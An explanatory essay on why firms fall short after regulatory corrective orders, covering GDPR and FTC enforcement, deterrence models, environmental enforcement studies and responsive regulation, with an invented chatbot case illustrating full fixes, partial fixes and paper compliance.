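# Why firms fail to remediate after regulatory orders, and what that predicts for AI oversight

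## What does a regulatory order ask of a firm, and what counts as fixing the problem?

When a regulator finds that a firm has broken the law, it can punish the firm, usually with a fine, and it can issue a corrective order, which is a binding instruction to change, limit or stop a practice. Some firms carry out these orders, but others pay a fine, write a policy or go to court while the practice continues. Governments are now giving regulators similar powers over artificial intelligence, so the reasons these orders succeed or fail are relevant to how well AI oversight can work.

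Much of the evidence about technology companies comes from privacy law. In the EU, data protection authorities such as France's CNIL and Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States has no comparable general privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, treats broken privacy promises and poor data security as "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

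### How a case runs

Under the GDPR, a European case usually starts with a complaint or an inspection. People can complain to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where they think the breach happened. An authority can also audit a firm, enter its premises and examine its equipment. If the case crosses borders, the authority in the country where the firm has its main EU establishment leads it. This lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding vote.

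The firm then has to take the necessary measures in all its EU establishments and notify the lead authority of what it has done, so the first account of the fix comes from the firm. The lead authority can ask its counterparts to help monitor whether a firm has carried out a measure, but the GDPR's rules on cross-border cooperation set no deadline for checking.

The case then closes or escalates. The firm can challenge the decision in court. If it ignores an order, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum applies whatever the original breach was. The maximum fine for poor data security, for example, is €10 million or 2%, so a firm that disobeys an order to improve its security doubles the most it can be fined. Regulatory theorists call this kind of escalation the enforcement pyramid.

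In the United States, firms rarely contest the regulator's case. The FTC (2025) explains that it investigates, generally out of public view, and can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a firm broke the law. The firm can fight the complaint before an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, then a federal appeals court. Or it can sign a consent order, a settlement in which it accepts binding duties, usually without admitting fault, and gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission publishes the draft order for public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final.

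Nearly all FTC privacy cases have ended in settlement, according to the law professors Solove and Hartzog in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*. Both sides have reasons to settle. In *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), lawyers who defend companies against the agency, cite bad publicity, the cost of a long lawsuit and disruption inside the firm. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the FTC as risk-averse and keen on an agreement that will hold up in court, and warns that the two sides may trade away individuals' privacy. These orders therefore reflect what the firm was willing to sign as well as what the agency thought necessary.

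Illuminate Education, which sells software to American schools, recently went through this process. According to the complaint, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*, hackers used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to reach the data of over 10 million students between December 2021 and January 2022. The FTC took public comments on a draft order until January 5, 2026. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, pressed for tighter limits on the data the company could keep, and EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the final version adopted many of its recommendations. The FTC approved that version by two votes to none in June 2026, nearly four and a half years after the breach.

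### The instruments

The GDPR's list of corrective powers, Article 58(2), has ten entries. Together with American practice, they come down to a handful of instruments.

- A warning comes before any breach. The authority tells a firm that a use of data it is planning would probably break the law.
- A reprimand is a formal rebuke for a breach that has already happened. It involves no payment and no instruction.
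- With a corrective order the authority tells the firm to bring its practice into line, and can specify how and by when. It can also order the firm to erase data, answer people's requests or tell them about a data breach.
- A ban stops a practice for a time or for good. European authorities can ban a use of data. The FTC has used a consent order to shut one man out of a whole trade, the sale of surveillance apps.
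- A fine is a payment for past conduct. A European authority can impose one on top of an order or instead of one, so a case can end with a payment and no instruction to change anything.
- A periodic penalty grows for each day a firm fails to comply. Article 58(2) does not include it, though EU countries may give their authorities extra powers.
- A consent order bundles several duties into one settlement, and the FTC relies on it heavily.

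The FTC relies on consent orders because it cannot fine a firm for an unfair or deceptive practice as such, although some other statutes do let it seek penalties, as Solove and Hartzog explain in a 2014 post. Once a firm is under an order, it can be penalized for violating it. The current maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* adds that each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate offence, which makes this the nearest American match to a periodic penalty. A firm that neglected one duty for a full year would face at most about $19.4 million, and a federal court would decide the amount.

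### What an FTC privacy order contains

Solove and Hartzog divide the typical order into nine parts. One prohibits the firm from repeating the conduct. Several deal with the consequences through payments, notices and refunds to customers, deletion of data, and corrections to the privacy policy. The rest are meant to keep the firm compliant and let the agency check that it is. They require a privacy or security programme, regular assessments by an outside professional, record-keeping and reports, and notice to the agency of changes such as a merger.

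The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc* shows how specific the duties in a regulatory order can be. The company must delete student data it does not need within 90 days, except data its school customers ask it to keep, and tell the FTC in writing which types it deleted. It must publish a schedule of how long it holds data and why. It also needs a written security programme with a named person in charge, a scan for weaknesses every four months and a simulated attack every year. The duties extend to successor products and companies, so renaming the software or selling the business does not end them.

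Every two years, an outside professional, usually paid by the firm, must assess the programme. An FTC official approves the choice of assessor. The assessor must cite specific evidence, state how many hours each team member worked and avoid relying mainly on management's word.

The deletion duty is easier to verify than the programme duty. Anyone with access to the databases can check whether the old records are still there. Whether a security programme is adequate is a matter of judgement, and a firm can have all the documents and still be insecure. Regulators nonetheless order programmes because they cannot foresee every way a firm might fail again.

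Illuminate's order lasts ten years. Until 1995, FTC orders never expired. Since then, the agency's own orders have lasted 20 years by default, while those it obtains from federal courts are still permanent (Villafranco and deLorimier). They want shorter terms, arguing that long ones burden firms and hold back innovation. In June, MLex (2026) reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told staff to examine whether the 20-year default still made sense. The agency had not formally changed it by August, according to *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree* (Bridegan and Karman, 2026), also written by lawyers who advise companies. The article describes the outside assessments as the largest single cost of an order.

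Other critics think these orders ask too little. When the FTC settled with the messaging service Snapchat in 2014, the journalist Farhad Manjoo wrote that such orders mainly lent legitimacy to what companies had planned to do anyway. Solove and Hartzog replied that companies fear the audits and the length of the orders, and that a proper programme can change a firm in ways a fine might not, because somebody inside has to take responsibility for the problem. Their account of how an order could work is plausible, but it includes no measurement of what firms did after signing.

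### Full fixes and four other responses

Remediation means ending the conduct a regulator found unlawful, repairing its effects and preventing its return. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU's own institutions, similarly describes the purpose of corrective powers as restoring compliance and preventing future violations (EDPS, 2021). Repair is easy to overlook, but without it a firm can stop collecting data unlawfully and still profit from the data it already holds. The FTC required repair in older software cases. Frostwire, whose program had exposed users' files to strangers, had to send out patches for earlier versions, and Sony BMG had to uninstall problematic software it had put on customers' computers.

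Firms' responses to orders fall short of this to different degrees, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company in the EU runs a companion chatbot. Users tick a box to say they are adults. After complaints from parents, a data protection authority opens an account posing as a twelve-year-old, and the chatbot soon produces sexual content. The authority finds that the company relied on consent that a child of that age cannot give. It orders the company to block children's access to sexual content within 60 days and to delete the intimate conversations it has stored from them.

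To fix the problem fully, the company would have to check ages in a way that a child cannot easily defeat, stop the chatbot from producing sexual content for children who get past the check, and delete the conversations, including any copies set aside for training. It would also have to repeat its tests after every update, since a new version of the model could bring the problem back.

In a partial fix, the company does some of this. It might filter typed messages in English but leave the voice mode and the Polish version unchanged, or check the age of new users but not of existing account holders. Some children are safer, and the company may sincerely believe it has finished.

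Paper compliance means meeting an order's formal requirements through policies, officers, reports and audits while the conduct the order targets stays largely the same. For example, an AI company could adopt a child safety policy, appoint a head of child safety, train its staff and hire an auditor who confirms that the policy exists, while its chatbot gives a twelve-year-old the same replies as before.

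The company might also relabel the practice under another legal ground. Instead of citing consent, it now states that it needs the conversations to perform its contract with the user, or that it has a legitimate interest in personalising the service. Changing the legal ground can be proper if the new ground fits the facts, but here it serves to keep an unchanged product running. It may also force the authority to investigate again, because the original finding dealt with consent. An order that only condemns the lack of valid consent leaves much more room for this move than one that, like this order, also states what children must not receive.

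Finally, the company can refuse, for example by ignoring the deadline or denying that the authority has any power over it. Firms have a right to appeal, so an appeal doesn't count as refusal. A company that switches off sexual content during its appeal has done more for children than one that only files a polished report.

These categories describe what happens to the practice, not the firm's motives. A firm can move between them or fall into two at once, for instance by writing policies around a partial fix.

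### Why success is hard to measure

A regulator can close a case without confirming that the firm fixed the problem. If the authority in the chatbot case closed its file after reading the company's report, it might record the same result for a full fix, a partial fix and paper compliance, because the report would sound confident in all three cases. Published figures seldom help much. The GDPR requires every authority to issue an annual report, which may list the types of infringement and the measures taken but need not state how many firms obeyed. The FTC states that it "monitors all its orders to ensure compliance", but that statement doesn't include a success rate.

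Counting repeat offenders seems more promising, but the count depends on which firms regulators check again. Suppose 40 of 100 firms under orders have not fixed the problem. A regulator that rechecks ten firms at random will find about four repeat offenders, so its records will show about four among 100 orders, a tenth of the true number. If it rechecks only the firms that attract complaints, the failure rate among them will probably be higher than the rate among all 100. Scandals also affect which firms regulators recheck. The FTC announced that it was reopening its investigation of Facebook, already under an order, as the first headlines about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke.

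Bridegan and Karman report that Ferguson wants an order's length to reflect the severity of the conduct and the risk that it will recur. Estimating that risk requires knowing how often firms relapse. Shorter orders would end the outside assessments sooner, so recorded violations could fall just because fewer people were looking for them.

The firms that receive orders are also an unusual group, because regulators tend to pick cases that are serious, conspicuous or easy to prove. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, note that talking to the regulator is a routine part of compliance in Europe, whereas in the United States it typically means that enforcement has begun. If so, some European firms probably fix problems after a conversation and never appear in the record of orders. The same paper predicts that the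 most obvious targets will settle for "superficially acceptable practices", since they expect authorities to pursue them whether or not they fully comply.

This selection can bias the results in either direction. If regulators issue orders to the most stubborn firms, orders will look less effective than they would be for an average firm. If they issue orders when firms' conduct is unusually bad, conduct may improve afterwards for unrelated reasons, and the improvement will be wrongly attributed to the order. A fairer test would examine a product before the order, after the deadline and again a year later, and do the same for similar firms that had received no order. For the invented chatbot, that would mean also opening accounts as a twelve-year-old on its competitors' services.

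## When does a fine change what a firm does?

Some firms continue an unlawful practice after a fine because it earns more than they expect enforcement to cost them. To change their behaviour, a regulator has to make continuing more expensive than stopping. Economists use the term deterrence for compliance that comes from the expected cost of being caught and punished.

### The deterrence model

In its simplest form, the model predicts that a firm will comply when

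G × T < p × q × F + L

The left side is what the firm gains by continuing. G is the gain per year, including any money saved by not fixing the problem, and T is the number of years. The right side is what continuing is likely to cost. F is the fine, p is the chance that the regulator imposes it, and q is the chance that it survives an appeal and the regulator collects it. L covers every other loss, such as lawsuits, departing customers and bad publicity.

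Suppose a company earns an extra €100 million a year from an unlawful use of personal data and expects to continue for four years. It thinks there is a 30% chance of a €200 million fine, and a 70% chance that such a fine would be upheld. The expected fine is 0.3 × 0.7 × €200 million, or €42 million, against a gain of €400 million. If the company cared only about money, it would continue unless it expected more than €358 million in other losses.

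To deter the company on its own, the fine would have to be about €1.9 billion, nearly five times the gain. The GDPR's 4% maximum reaches that amount only for firms with worldwide turnover of about €48 billion or more.

| Change to the example | Expected fine | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| None | €42m | €400m |
| The fine rises to €1 billion | €210m | €400m |
| A €200m fine becomes certain (p = 1) | €140m | €400m |
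| A €1 billion fine becomes certain | €700m | €400m |
| A €200m fine becomes certain, and the practice can last only one year | €140m | €100m |

The company would still profit from not complying if the fine were five times larger, or if the original fine were certain. It would comply if the regulator made both changes. It would also comply if the original fine were certain and it expected only one year of extra income, so a regulator that acts quickly can deter with a much smaller fine.

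The model treats a 21% chance of losing €200 million as equivalent to a certain loss of €42 million, although some managers would pay a lot to avoid the gamble. It leaves out delay, which makes a fine cheaper because the firm can use the money in the meantime. It also leaves out managers who obey the law because they think they should.

### Why a fine may not affect next year's decision

Once a company has paid a fine, stopping the practice won't bring the money back, so the payment itself is no longer a factor in whether it continues the practice next year.

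Suppose the regulator had fined the company €500 million, more than it earned from the practice over all four years. The company could still earn €100 million next year by continuing. If it saw a 10% chance of another €500 million fine that year, and again a 70% chance that the fine would hold up, the expected cost would be only €35 million. The company would still have a financial reason to continue, even though it had lost money on the practice overall.

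The earlier fine affects this decision only by changing what the company expects. The company might learn that the regulator is more determined than it had assumed, or that the courts will back large fines. The regulator might warn that the next fine will be bigger. But the company might conclude that the regulator has closed the case and moved on to other firms.

A corrective order deals with the future more directly, and a periodic penalty charges the firm for disobeying it, but the penalty can be too low. A penalty of €100,000 a day adds up to only €36.5 million a year, so the company in the example could pay all of it and keep €63.5 million of its annual gain. The penalty would have to exceed about €274,000 a day to remove the gain, and more if the company expected to avoid some of the payments. The nearest American equivalent is capped at about $19.4 million a year for one neglected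 duty and would fall even further short.

To set the right price, a regulator needs to know roughly what the practice earns, and the firm usually has much better figures.

### What reviews of the evidence found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, examines the evidence on whether firms respond to punishment as the model predicts. It defines corporate crime as any conduct by a company, or by employees on its behalf, that the law forbids and can punish, so it covers price-fixing, pollution, financial violations and unsafe workplaces.

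Simpson and colleagues summarised 106 studies and found no consistent evidence that fines and other punitive sanctions reduced offending by companies. Two of their company-level averages showed a slight deterrent effect and one showed a slight increase in offending, but all three effects were small enough to be due to chance.

The results for regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, were contradictory. Studies that compared groups of companies found substantially less offending where regulators were more active, while studies that correlated regulatory activity with offending found slightly more, though this could be chance. Combinations of measures had a small but consistent deterrent effect. For companies, the average correlation was 0.11, so the measures would account for only about 1% of the variation in offending. These studies looked at companies at a single point in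 time, so they can't show that the measures came before the improvement.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that pooled 80 effect sizes, or standardised measures of how strongly an intervention was related to offending, from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single intervention that significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combined interventions consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The team recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, and a mix of interventions rather than one.

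The two reviews come from the same team, so the second does not independently confirm the first. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat et al., 2024), a newer review of 35 articles, reached a similar conclusion. Its results for sanctions were mixed, while inspections appeared more effective.

This doesn't show that fines are useless, partly because corporate crime is such a broad category. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by members of the original team, argues that pooling studies is problematic when researchers define a subject this loosely. An average across price-fixing and river pollution could hide a strong effect on one of them.

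The other reason is that, as with orders, regulators don't choose their targets at random. If they visit the worst offenders most often, inspections will correlate with violations even if every visit reduces them. This might explain part of the contradiction in the reviews. Careful studies of a single industry can correct for this selection, and the best examples come from environmental enforcement.

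### Why fines worked on American paper mills

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States. They used monthly records from 1988 to 1996 on two common water pollutants and on the inspections, fines and formal orders that followed violations. Twenty-three authorities regulated the mills, but only eight of them fined any mill for these pollutants.

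One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year and by about 27% in the second year. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined. They cut their violations almost as much as the fined mill did, apparently because they had learned that their regulator was willing to impose fines. In the model, one mill's fine raised p for all of its neighbours.

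The size of a fine mattered much less than whether regulators issued one. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about another 1%. An extra inspection also helped, but less than an extra fine, and the effect faded quickly.

Shimshack and Ward found that formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect on how often mills exceeded their pollution limits over the next two years. These included administrative orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders, so the finding bears directly on the corrective orders that privacy regulators issue. But Shimshack and Ward did not check whether each mill carried out the steps its order required.

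Shimshack and Ward also corrected for regulators targeting bad firms. Inspections were associated with more violations before the correction and fewer after it. However, the mills reported their own pollution, so a mill might have responded to a fine by lying more. To check for this, the researchers compared reported violations in months when an inspector was present with those in months when none was. They found no significant difference, even among mills in places with a recent fine.

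Other research on pollution supports the general result. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the mostly American evidence and concluded that enforcement reduces violations at the targeted firm and at other firms, and also reduces pollution itself. Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, drew on research into workplace safety and tax as well. They also found important deterrent effects, but concluded that deterrence could not explain everything firms do.

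The mills were in some ways easy to deter. They had to measure their pollution and report it every month, and employees who falsified a report risked prison. The regulator therefore knew about most violations, and a mill's main uncertainty was whether it would be punished for them. A single fine could greatly change how likely a mill thought punishment was. Violations were also fairly rare (just over 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month), and a mill could often avoid them through better maintenance or more careful operation.

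Privacy regulators are rarely in this position. Companies don't send them monthly reports of unlawful data use, so they have to discover violations before they can punish them. The gain from breaking the law can also be far larger if a company's main product depends on the data. Fines of the same relative size would probably have less effect in privacy cases.

In the 2011 fiscal year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions cost companies $168 million in fines but required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control. The required investment was more than 100 times the fines. If the results from the paper mills apply more widely, the fines may have mattered mainly because they made the demand for investment credible.

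### How Australian managers weighed the risk

The deterrence model is about what managers expect, but few studies have asked them directly. One exception is *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006), which reports a survey of 999 of the 2,500 largest businesses in Australia. The survey covered competition and consumer protection law and ran from mid-2004 to mid-2005. The researchers first interviewed 100 people, including staff of the regulator (the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission), lawyers, and business people who had faced enforcement. They found no major response bias by firm size or industry.

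The survey asked managers how likely and how serious they thought enforcement would be, and what they stood to gain from complying or not complying. It also covered informal losses, such as criticism from customers and other outsiders. The researchers compared the answers with what each firm did to manage compliance.

In *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) found that calculation played a real but limited role in compliance. The perceived probability of enforcement mattered more than the severity of the sanction. Managers' belief that compliance was good for business also mattered, and the firm's size, resources and management style had separate effects. Parker and Nielsen concluded that higher sanctions alone were unlikely to produce more compliance.

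Managers had reason to doubt that the regulator would act against them. In the 2003–04 financial year it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, escalated 634 to investigation and took 20 to court. Although many of the complaints presumably did not involve a breach of the law, these figures suggest a very low p.

In the basic formula, doubling the probability of a fine has the same effect as doubling its size. If managers pay more attention to probability, as the survey suggests, a regulator would do better to impose more fines rather than larger ones. The wider evidence is divided. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, some earlier research found probability had the larger effect, while experiments found severity did.

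One of the interviews also suggests that the size of a fine can matter when it starts out trivial. *How much does it hurt?* (Parker, 2008) quotes a member of a cartel that began before 1993, when the maximum penalty for a company rose from A$250,000 to A$10 million. He called fines of around A$100,000 "unquestionably palatable" and said the cartel would never have happened if its members had known what they would later pay. He was speaking in hindsight, after the larger fines had arrived, but his account fits the model well.

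In 2007, after the survey, Australia raised the maximum fine again, to as much as three times the illegal gain. Without other losses, a fine of that size deters a firm only if the firm sees more than a one-in-three chance of having to pay it.

The survey measured how firms managed compliance, such as through training, complaint handling and oversight, but not how often they broke the law. Parker says further research would be needed to establish how much managers' perceptions of costs and gains affect actual compliance. Parker and Nielsen quote the regulator's deputy chair, Louise Sylvan, as saying that penalties and court orders could hit a company hard and still fail to bring lasting change.

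### Do investors punish privacy fines?

Even a modest fine could deter a firm if it caused large losses elsewhere (L in the formula). For a listed company, those losses may show up in the share price. Researchers look for them with an event study, which compares how the shares moved after an announcement with an estimate of how they would normally have moved with the rest of the market.

In *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues examined 25 announcements of fines from 2019, mostly involving European companies. On average, shares did about 1% worse than expected from the day of the announcement through the third trading day after it. The loss had disappeared by the tenth trading day. The fines averaged about 0.15% of the companies' annual revenue, far below the GDPR's 4% maximum.

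The researchers emphasise that firms' market value almost always fell by much more than the fine. In the most extreme case, the bank BNP Paribas lost nearly €1 billion in value after a fine of €2,000. The fine is very unlikely to have caused that loss, since share prices move for many reasons, and in a sample of 25 a few coincidences can affect the average. The researchers also tried ten time windows and concentrated on the one with the largest fall, which tends to make an effect look stronger than it is.

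Ford and colleagues found no obvious link between the size of a fine and the share price reaction. Shares fell more clearly after fines in Spain and Romania, where the authorities issued many fines, mostly small ones. The researchers suggest that investors respond more to the number of fines than to their size. That would match what Australian managers said about probability, though the suggestion rests on 15 announcements.

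They also looked at four large fines that companies had contested. Three shrank sharply, including Marriott's, which fell from £99.2 million to £18.4 million, so the example's 70% chance that a fine survives may be too high. The reductions had no statistically clear effect on share prices.

*High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed Firms* (Pulcini, 2026), a later event study limited to fines above €1 million, found that reactions differed widely between companies, with some much more exposed to reputational and regulatory risk than others. An average of 1% may therefore describe few companies well.

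Investors may also react before a regulator imposes any fine. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* reports on research into data breaches. In the five days around news of a breach, companies covered by the GDPR lost up to 5.3% of their share value compared with companies outside it. The researchers thought investors were anticipating fines and litigation. If so, the share price already reflects part of the penalty when the regulator announces it, and studies of price changes around fine announcements will understate the total loss.

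But a data breach is an accident that a company would rather avoid, whereas the practice in the example brings in €100 million a year. Investors who value that income may be content for the company to pay the fine and continue. A 1% fall in its shares would cover the missing €358 million only if the company were worth about €36 billion and the fall were permanent. In the 2019 sample, the fall reversed within about two weeks.

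## Does raising the pressure step by step work?

When a fine is too small to change what a firm does, the regulator can respond more harshly next time. Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should start with persuasion, then escalate or relent depending on how the firm responds. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set it out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, and many governments have since adopted versions of it.

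### The enforcement pyramid

Baldwin and Black (2008) recount in *Really Responsive Regulation* that scholars had long disagreed about whether companies obey the law only under threat of tough sanctions or whether persuasion is enough. Ayres and Braithwaite asked instead when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade, and proposed an enforcement pyramid. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades. It can then escalate through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking the firm's licence at the top. The pyramid narrows because most cases are expected to end near the base.

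The regulator moves up and down by "tit for tat", a game theory strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It starts with persuasion, which takes few resources and is often sufficient. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, explains that people often comply once they are convinced that a law is right, and that unnecessary force can make them resist. If a firm takes advantage of this patience, the regulator escalates. If the firm then reforms, the regulator goes back to cooperating, so even a firm it has punished has something to gain by complying. Firms take the mild sanctions seriously because they know that ignoring them could lead to the severe ones at the top.

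In the invented chatbot case, an authority using the pyramid would first explain the problem to the company and agree a date for the fix. If the authority's test account still received sexual content after that date, the authority would issue a corrective order, then add a periodic penalty, and finally ban the service. If the company fixed the product after the order, the authority would return to ordinary conversations with it.

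Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar pyramid for whole industries. A government would first let an industry regulate itself and, if that failed, move towards detailed rules with automatic punishment.

### Why a closely watched firm might comply

Economists reached a similar idea while trying to explain why many firms comply even though inspections are rare and fines are low. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, by Cason and Gangadharan, describes the explanation Harrington offered in 1988. In his model, the regulator seldom inspects firms in an ordinary group, but it inspects firms in a watched group more often and fines them more heavily. An ordinary firm caught breaking the rules moves to the watched group, and a watched firm that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back.

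Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period. The regulator inspects 10% of ordinary firms and 30% of watched firms. It fines a watched firm 20 if it finds a violation, but never fines ordinary firms. A watched firm that passes an inspection always returns to the ordinary group. Firms care slightly less about future costs than present ones, so a cost of 1 in the next period counts as 0.95 today.

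A firm that thought only about the current period would never comply. Even in the watched group, its expected fine would be 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is less than the cost of 10. To see what a firm that looks ahead would do, let V₁ be its total future cost when it is in the ordinary group and V₂ its total future cost when it is in the watched group. If it violates in the ordinary group and complies in the watched group, then

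V₁ = 0.95 × (0.9 V₁ + 0.1 V₂)

V₂ = 10 + 0.95 × (0.3 V₁ + 0.7 V₂)

Solving these gives a V₁ of about 44 and a V₂ of about 67. The same method gives the costs of the other strategies.

| Strategy | Total cost, starting in the ordinary group | Total cost, starting in the watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 200 | 200 |
| Comply only when watched | 44 | 67 |
| Never comply | 79 | 120 |

Complying only when watched is the cheapest strategy, whichever group a firm starts in. A watched firm pays 10 to comply, but complying gives it a 30% chance of returning to the ordinary group. Being in that group next period is worth about 22 to the firm, so the chance is worth about 6.6. Complying therefore costs it about 3.4 on net, compared with an expected fine of 6 if it violates.

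In the long run, as many firms enter the watched group as leave it each period. Since 10% of ordinary firms enter and 30% of watched firms leave, there are three times as many ordinary firms as watched ones. A quarter of firms are therefore watched and complying at any time. The regulator inspects 15% of all firms per period on average. If it spread those inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 3, and no firm would comply.

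Economists call this effect leverage. With these inspection rates, a watched firm will comply as long as doing so costs less than about 18, three times the expected fine. But this depends on firms believing they can get out of the watched group. The firm in the example would stop complying if a clean inspection gave it only a one-in-ten chance of release, or if it valued the next period at less than about 74% of the present one.

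The result is also modest, because three-quarters of firms still break the rules, and those are the firms in good standing. In the model, a regulator with a small budget and low fines can get some compliance, but most people would expect more from an order to stop an unlawful practice.

### The laboratory test

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who played firms and earned real money based on their choices. The students faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 in the ordinary group, and a 50% chance and a fine of 300 in the watched group. The researchers varied the cost of complying and the chance that a clean inspection would return a watched student to the ordinary group. Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, which gave the students a reason to think ahead.

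The table shows how often students in the watched group broke the rules.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release | Predicted violations | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |

In the key case, compliance cost 200 and the chance of release was 90%. The expected fine was only 150, so students who considered one round at a time would have violated. Instead, students in the watched group complied 63% of the time. When the chance of release fell to 10%, their compliance fell to 51%. Violations were more common in the ordinary group than in the watched group in every version of the experiment.

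The students chose the more profitable option more often as its advantage grew, rather than switching from always complying to never complying at the point the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan found that this kind of imperfect calculation explained the results better than a dislike of risk. In the key case, some students complied in the ordinary group when they had no financial reason to, and others violated in the watched group when complying would have been more profitable. These errors almost cancelled out, so students complied about 30% of the time overall, close to the model's long-run prediction of 31%.

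People don't calculate perfectly, which is a reason to set the pressure above the bare minimum. In the worked example, the regulator could cut its inspection rates to about 7% and 20%, and a perfectly rational firm would still comply when watched. But the firm would gain only about 0.3 by complying, and the students often ignored small differences.

Students risking a few dollars are a poor stand-in for a large company, but some evidence comes from real firms. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Helland found in 1998 that regulators inspected American pulp and paper firms more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. In a 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, Eckert found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

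### What escalation achieved against air pollution

The best estimate of the benefits of escalation comes from enforcement of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts can label a plant a "high priority violator" for a serious or repeated breach. The plant then faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for resolving its violations, and it can lose the label only after resolving all of them.

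The working-paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how escalating pressure affected a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011 somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak released benzene and other pollutants. Regulators made the refinery a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, they doubled the fine. The pressure continued until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment. It returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

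The researchers had records of more than 100,000 plants in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected 8% of plants in compliance, 23% of ordinary violators and 40% of high priority violators. Average fines per quarter for these three groups were $40, $610 and $8,050. High priority status itself was also about as costly to plants as an additional fine of $10,900 a quarter, possibly because it harmed their local reputation.

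Blundell and colleagues used these records to estimate what repairs and penalties cost each plant, then simulated a system without escalation. In the published version of the study (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), pollution damage in that system was 164% higher when regulators collected the same total in fines. To keep the damage at its actual level, regulators would have to raise fines by 519%, to about six times as much.

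Escalation saves so much because plants differ in their repair costs, which regulators cannot see. Plants with cheap repairs may make them while still ordinary violators. Plants with expensive repairs can wait until they become high priority violators, when the added pressure makes the repair worthwhile. A flat fine high enough to make these plants act would charge all the others far more than necessary. Consistent with this, ordinary violators invested in about 5% of quarters and high priority violators in about 17.5%.

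Only about half of the high priority violators that made these investments were back in compliance the next quarter, and one in four were still high priority violators. A regulator that closed the case when the plant bought the equipment would have missed many failed repairs.

No regulator actually removed escalation, so the 164% and 519% figures depend on plants weighing costs much as the model assumes. In the working paper, making the existing escalation steeper had little further effect on pollution.

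### Tests of responsive regulation

The pollution study is about plants that respond to costs, whereas responsive regulation is also about trust, fairness and whether firms accept the law. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) looked at both by asking firms how the regulator had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had reacted in turn. It used the survey of large Australian businesses that also supplied evidence on deterrence.

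Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that the regulator used tit for tat at all. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that firms behaved better, but their attitudes did not improve. Nielsen and Parker also examined a gentler version of the theory based on restorative justice, which emphasises dialogue and repairing harm. This version improved firms' attitudes but not their behaviour. Neither version had all the effects the theory predicted, and the effects of tit for tat are hard to measure because it was rarely used.

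The most favourable result comes from sales tax. Christian (2017), in *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement*, studied enforcement against businesses that had evaded the tax or kept the money they had collected. Officials worked closely with each business and held back harsher penalties if it cooperated. This produced $322.19 in tax assessments for every dollar it cost, compared with $5.21 for enforcement that relied on deterrence alone. The indirect effect on other businesses was about twice as large as the direct effect.

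A 60-fold difference is so large that it probably reflects more than the method. The study was a quasi-experiment without random assignment, so the groups of businesses may have differed from the start. An assessment is also only a bill, so it does not show whether the business paid or complied in later years.

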